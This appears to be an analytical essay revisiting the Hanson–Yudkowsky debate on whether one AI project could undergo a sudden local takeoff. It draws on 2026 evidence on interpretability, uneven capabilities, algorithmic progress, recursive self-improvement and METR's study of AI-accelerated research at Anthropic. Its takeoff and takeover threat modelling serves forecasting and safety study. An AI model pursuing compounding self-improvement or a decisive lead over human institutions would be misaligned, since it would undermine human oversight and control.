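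Larger language models also use more parts at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activity in the specialised blocks of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same rise and measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 35 times as many neurons, so it needs about twenty times as many for each token. By this measure, complexity has grown with capability, but training supplied it while the basic design stayed much the same.

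Researchers still disagree about how much of a network anyone understands. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two critics of Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks it is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

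A readable neuron is also much smaller than a tool in Hanson's sense. A neuron that responds to the *Titanic* can't do a mental task by itself, and thousands of such neurons could all serve one general reasoning process. As an example of how widely one part can be useful, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in a Llama model that adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. They also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get one fact wrong. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that further training reuses functions that neurons had already acquired, so a model has many parts but doesn't need a new set for each new skill.

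### Uneven ability in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. A system that needed new engineering for each kind of problem could not have done this. Still, mathematics is only one field, and its answers are unusually easy to check.

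The leading models are better in some fields than in others. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index and also scores some fields separately. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in mathematics. In software engineering, it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering.

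The gaps are larger in ordinary work. Epoch tested models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded them by the standard it sets for employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra again averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

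Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do, partly because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and because companies sometimes train models for the test. How well a general learning method does may therefore depend on what people can measure.

A model may improve fastest where its trainers can score its answers, even if the training method would work anywhere. This would explain the uneven results about as well as Hanson's idea of partly general tools does. To tell the two explanations apart, one would need to know how much a model's work in law or design improves after training in mathematics.

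Either way, AI's abilities are much less uneven than they used to be. Deep Blue could only play chess. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence with gaps.

### Hanson's timelines

In September 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. He had made a similar estimate in 2012 by asking AI researchers how much progress they had seen and projecting that rate forward. He regarded the excitement of 2019 as the latest in a series of booms, each with its own impressive demonstrations. He said that people with long experience of AI could look at AlphaGo and list the simplifying assumptions that had made Go easier than most problems.

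Hanson's view of how progress happens made him more confident that human-level AI was far off. Suppose it is expected in 200 years. If it depends on one discovery that could come at any time, the chance of its arriving next year is about 1 in 200. If it depends on many small advances, the chance is far lower, because no single advance would be enough. Hanson thought AI depended on many small advances and that researchers could tell they were not close.

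Seven years later, that forecast looks much too slow. At a steady pace over a hundred years, AI would have covered about 7% of the remaining distance by now. Epoch's tests don't measure that distance, but models that meet two-thirds or more of an employer's requirements are probably well past 7%. The same models still fall short of the employee standard, so full human-level AI has not arrived and Hanson's forecast has not strictly failed.

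Part of the error may come from the 2012 method, which assumed that research would continue at its past rate. But Hanson also expected people to make the many small advances themselves, one area at a time. A language model learns many skills in a single training run, so its abilities can depend on as much detail as Hanson thought without people having to work out that detail over a century.

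## Whether many tools would prevent a sudden local takeoff

Someone could agree that a mind needs thousands of tools and still expect one project to quickly overtake all the others. Hanson's conclusion also depends on how improvements reach those tools, how big the improvements are, and how soon rivals get them.

### The growth a local takeoff requires

Suppose a project starts with one ten-thousandth of the capability of the rest of the world and draws level in four weeks. It has to gain tenfold on the world every week. In general, a project that starts with a fraction $s$ of the rest of the world's capability and has $T$ weeks to catch up needs a weekly gain of

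$$\left(\frac{1}{s}\right)^{1/T}, \qquad \text{here } 10{,}000^{1/4} = 10.$$

This is growth relative to everyone else. If the world were doubling every four weeks, the project would have to grow almost twelvefold a week.

The required growth rate falls quickly if the project has more time or starts out larger. Over a year, the same small project needs to gain about 19% a week. A project that starts at a tenth of the world's capability needs 78% a week to catch up in four weeks, and under 5% a week to do it in a year. Hanson's objection was to a small project taking off suddenly. In 2014 he wrote on Overcoming Bias that this would take far more innovation than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

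### When one advance improves every tool

Let a system's ability be the average quality of $N$ equally weighted tools,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i,$$

and let every tool start with a quality of 1. Doubling the quality of one tool adds 10% to ability if there are ten tools, but only 0.1% if there are 1,000. This is the arithmetic behind Hanson's inference from many tools to small steps.

If someone finds a better learning method that makes every tool 20% better, ability rises by 20% whether there are ten tools or a million. Having many tools slows progress only if people have to improve each one separately. Hanson thought they did, but one training run now improves many of a language model's skills at once.

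An average is a generous way to combine tools, though, because strong ones make up for weak ones. Suppose a research project has 1,000 steps that take an hour each, and an AI learns to do 900 of them instantly. The project still takes 100 hours, which is only ten times faster. To go 10,000 times faster, it would have to take six minutes. If a general method misses even a few tools, those few can limit the speed of the whole project. This is probably the best argument for Hanson's conclusion that still holds now that language models exist.

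### Lumpy innovation

A tiny project wouldn't overtake the rest of the world with a 20% gain. The project would need an enormous advance, or a long series of smaller ones that nobody else had. In March 2018 Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that the main reason he knew of to expect local progress was that AI might be unusually lumpy, meaning that more of its progress would come in large advances, so a team that found one could jump far ahead. He accepts that nuclear weapons and the origin of humans may be exceptions to the usual pattern of small advances.

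Hanson proposed a test using citations. Bigger advances should attract more of them, so in a lumpy field a few papers should collect an unusually large share. The ratio $c/c_0$ of a paper's citations to the average for its field and year has nearly the same distribution in most fields. If machine learning is much lumpier than other research, its distribution should differ, but Hanson expected it not to.

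Hanson soon added that the test could fail if researchers cite an advance according to its rank in the field rather than its size. If the best advance in one field provides half of all progress and the best in another provides a twentieth, both might get the same share of citations because both rank first. He thought this unlikely and wanted clear evidence for it. But the idea that citations measure size badly is at least as plausible as the idea that nearly all fields are equally lumpy. Papers also gain citations partly because they already have many. Hanson suggested that data on the value of patents might be more directly relevant.

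A commenter on the post also objected that the first nuclear bomb depended on many small improvements, none of which produced any explosion alone. Together they raised the yield from zero to the equivalent of 22,000 tons of TNT. Small steps can end in a sudden jump if the product does nothing until the last step is in place. Language models haven't followed this pattern, since companies could sell weak versions along the way.

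A more direct test is to remove an advance and measure how much more computation a model then needs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) did this for language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Other researchers had estimated that better methods between 2012 and 2023 let developers train a model to the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computation. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold reduction. Most of it came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design that reads a text in order and keeps a running memory, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

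| Change | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |

The shares use a log scale because the gains multiply. On these figures, progress in training methods has been much lumpier than Hanson expected.

However, this lump arrived over several years. The transformer's advantage grows with computing power, and Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. The rest came as developers built bigger models in the following years. Google researchers also published the design in 2017, so anyone could use it. The largest advance in the period therefore gave no single project a lasting lead, so lumpiness alone isn't enough for a local takeoff.

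Multiplying the gains measured for each of the small advances predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but combining them gave only a 7.9-fold improvement. A project that collects many small tricks in private may therefore end up with a smaller lead than their separate gains suggest.

The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, the adjustable weights in a network, and the figures for 2023 are extrapolated over a huge range. These figures leave out most changes in training data and everything after 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) quotes an older survey by Katja Grace, which found that algorithms for chess, Go and several other problems had improved in mostly incremental steps, along a fairly smooth curve. Both findings can be right, because performance can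 rise smoothly after a single big discovery if people need years to build the computers that exploit it.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped developers with the most computing power far more than they have helped small developers. A method that helps only at large scale may also look unremarkable in a small test, so a team without many computers might not realise what it had found.

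### Lumpy tasks

Tasks can also be lumpy, a distinction Hanson drew in his 2019 Overcoming Bias post *How Lumpy AI Services?*. The post responds to a report by Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology. Drexler expects powerful AI to take the form of many services, such as translating, planning or testing software, often supplied by separate firms. Learning how to do a task would be a separate service from doing it. Each service would be too narrow to pose much risk of taking over the world.

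An innovation is lumpy if it brings a lot of progress at once, and a task is lumpy if splitting it among several systems would waste a lot of effort. For instance, a firm negotiating a contract in France may do better with one system that understands the whole deal than with separate systems for the language, the law and the price.

Some of Drexler's critics expected many such tasks. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that deep learning usually works better when one system learns a whole job than when engineers divide the job into parts. Hanson replied that the critics were making a mistake about software similar to the one Marx and Engels made about firms when they expected capitalism to produce a few giant monopolies. Most scholars now disagree with Marx and Engels, because a firm usually does better to buy what it needs unless the work requires close coordination with its main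 decisions. Hanson also thought that AI systems with a much larger scope would need much more internal structure than those of 2019.

So far Shah has been closer to the truth about tasks, since one language model now does the work that Drexler divided among many services. But no single company controls the market. Several sell such models, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's best were only two points apart on Epoch's index this autumn. If one company did pull ahead, its product would already cover a wide range of work, and the protection Drexler saw in dividing that work among many services would be missing.

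### Whether self-improvement compounds

Yudkowsky thinks a small project could still get far enough because each improvement helps it make the next. In December 2008 he suggested judging the strength of such a feedback loop by how much faster researchers would work if they were given a much better version of their own product. He guessed that if Intel's engineers received computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that nobody could copy them, the next doubling in chip performance might take seventeen months instead of eighteen, which would be a weak loop.

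He then imagined engineers who were themselves software running on the chips they designed. Their first doubling takes eighteen months. They now think twice as fast, so the second takes nine months and the third four and a half, and the whole endless series is over within three years. If $y$ is the working time the engineers have experienced and chip speed grows exponentially with it, then

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = e^{y}, \qquad y = -\ln(C - t),$$

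and $y$ becomes infinite at the finite time $C$. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast, and he accepted that physical limits would intervene. Hanson replied that a loop in which several things encourage one another need not accelerate at all, and that the model left out the usual items in even the simplest models of economic growth.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put many of those items in. They use elasticities, where an elasticity of 0.5 means that a 1% rise in one thing raises another by 0.5%. Let $A$ be the efficiency of AI algorithms, $\dot{A}$ the rate at which researchers improve it, and $C$ the capability of the resulting models. With a fixed number of people and computers, progress speeds up by itself if

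$$\varepsilon_{\dot{A},A} + \varepsilon_{\dot{A},C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people make the easy discoveries first. The second term measures the loop through AI, in which better algorithms make better models, which help to find better algorithms. If the first term were 0.4, the loop would have to contribute more than 0.6 for the sum to pass the threshold of 1. Below that threshold, AI speeds up research, but the growth rate gradually falls unless companies keep adding people or computers.

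In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that each extra point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They put the actual figure at around 9% since coding agents arrived and thought it was rising. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and a modest error could change the conclusion.

Better evidence came in November from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Its staff studied Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal performance data and interviews with about fifteen employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when it includes models from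 other laboratories. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much research labour must speed up to produce such a doubling. Progress comes from more computing power as well as better methods, so methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Cotra rounds this up to about ten because the easy ideas run out sooner. Some Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up. Even so, a tenfold gain in labour has produced only about a twofold gain in progress, much as in the project with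 1,000 steps. Cotra nevertheless thinks the gains could compound very rapidly, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

AI's share of the research is large but uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decided which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from OpenAI's November figures that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

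METR also tests public models, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. METR measures, among other things, how long a task a model can complete, in human working time, and how fast that length doubles. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the task lengths themselves were less reliable. But benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that extrapolating from benchmarks gives task lengths 33 times those OpenAI measures in its own work and 41 times Google's, at an 80% success rate.

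METR's twofold figure compares Anthropic with its own past, but a local takeoff depends on how fast one project gains on everyone else. If rivals are speeding up at the same rate, Anthropic is not gaining on them.

### Whether improvements stay inside one system

Hanson's main answer to compounding is that feedback gives a project little advantage if it helps rivals nearly as much. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that rivals would benefit much less. In his example, two AIs that see an apple for the first time each form their own concept of it and build further ideas on that concept. Their thoughts are soon in different languages, even if both run the same code, and different designs raise the barrier further. He observed that people writing a new AI program never bought ready-made knowledge from another program, because it was easier to start with data and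 redo the learning. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to sell to a system with different code, so the improvements and their compounding gains would stay local. He made an exception for abstract insights, but thought that AIs able to use those would already be capable of doing AI research.

Hanson replied in a post called "Shared AI Wins" that new technologies nearly always start in a "dizzying variety of styles" and then converge. Inventors once built steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. As people learn what works, standards form, and anyone who sticks with an odd design tends to fail. He expected researchers' incompatible AI designs to give way to commercial systems with shared standards, which would let many groups build on one another's improvements.

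Yudkowsky was right that nobody can transfer a concept directly from one network to another with a different design, but this has mattered much less than he expected. The leading developers converged on the transformer, as Hanson's account predicts, and their models share a language because they all learned from human text. A company can train its model on another model's answers without understanding how either one represents an apple. The 2023 review of the debate favored Hanson on sharing for much the same reasons.

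Secrecy is now the stronger barrier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If the information could do that, the improvements would work elsewhere, as Hanson would expect, but rivals can't get them.

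Hanson had argued that a secretive project deprives itself of revenue. Anthropic avoids much of that loss by selling the use of its models while keeping its methods private. Its customers, including people building rival AI, benefit from the models they can buy, but not from better ones that the company so far uses only internally.

A delay matters more when growth is faster. If rivals follow the same path $d$ weeks behind a leader whose capability doubles every $T$ weeks, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{d/T}$. A thirteen-week delay therefore makes the leader twice as capable as its rivals if capability doubles every thirteen weeks, and 8,192 times as capable if it doubles every week. Hanson thinks the whole economy could double weekly, and at that rate an ordinary commercial lead could become overwhelming. He can reply that copying would speed up too, since the rivals would also have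 much better tools. It is hard to say whether copying would speed up as much, especially if the leader stops releasing its best models.

Hanson's view is compatible with a fast takeoff shared by several firms. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google kept overtaking one another during an intelligence explosion, the takeoff would be sudden but not local. Each of these companies is also larger than the tiny project in his 2014 argument. If one of them did pull away, it would start with a sizeable share of the world's AI, and the many-tools argument would be much weaker in that case.

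### A learning method nobody has found

All this evidence is about language models, and a different kind of AI might behave differently. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that language models get most of their ability from imitating human text and won't lead to superintelligence. He thinks the human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that lets people solve problems their ancestors never faced, and that nobody yet knows how to build it. Once a team gets such a method to do anything impressive, he expects superintelligence to take little further work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years. He also expects the method to need far less computing power than today's models. A small group could then jump ahead even if its AI never improved its own code.

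In the toy model, this would be a learning method that enormously raised the quality of every tool. Hanson replied in 2008 that a good architecture doesn't get an AI very far unless it can "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Getting that content is less of an obstacle now, because language models can absorb much of it by reading, and a small team can download a great deal of text.

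The evidence that such a method exists comes mainly from the brain, and people need years of childhood and a whole culture to use theirs well. Most of the transformer's benefit went to developers with huge amounts of computing power, which is a discouraging precedent for a small team. The rest of the world is also becoming harder to overtake as language models improve. If the method is as simple as Byrnes thinks, a leak could end the lead, because a rival who learned the main idea would need no more than those 30 person-years and could put far more people and computers to work on it.
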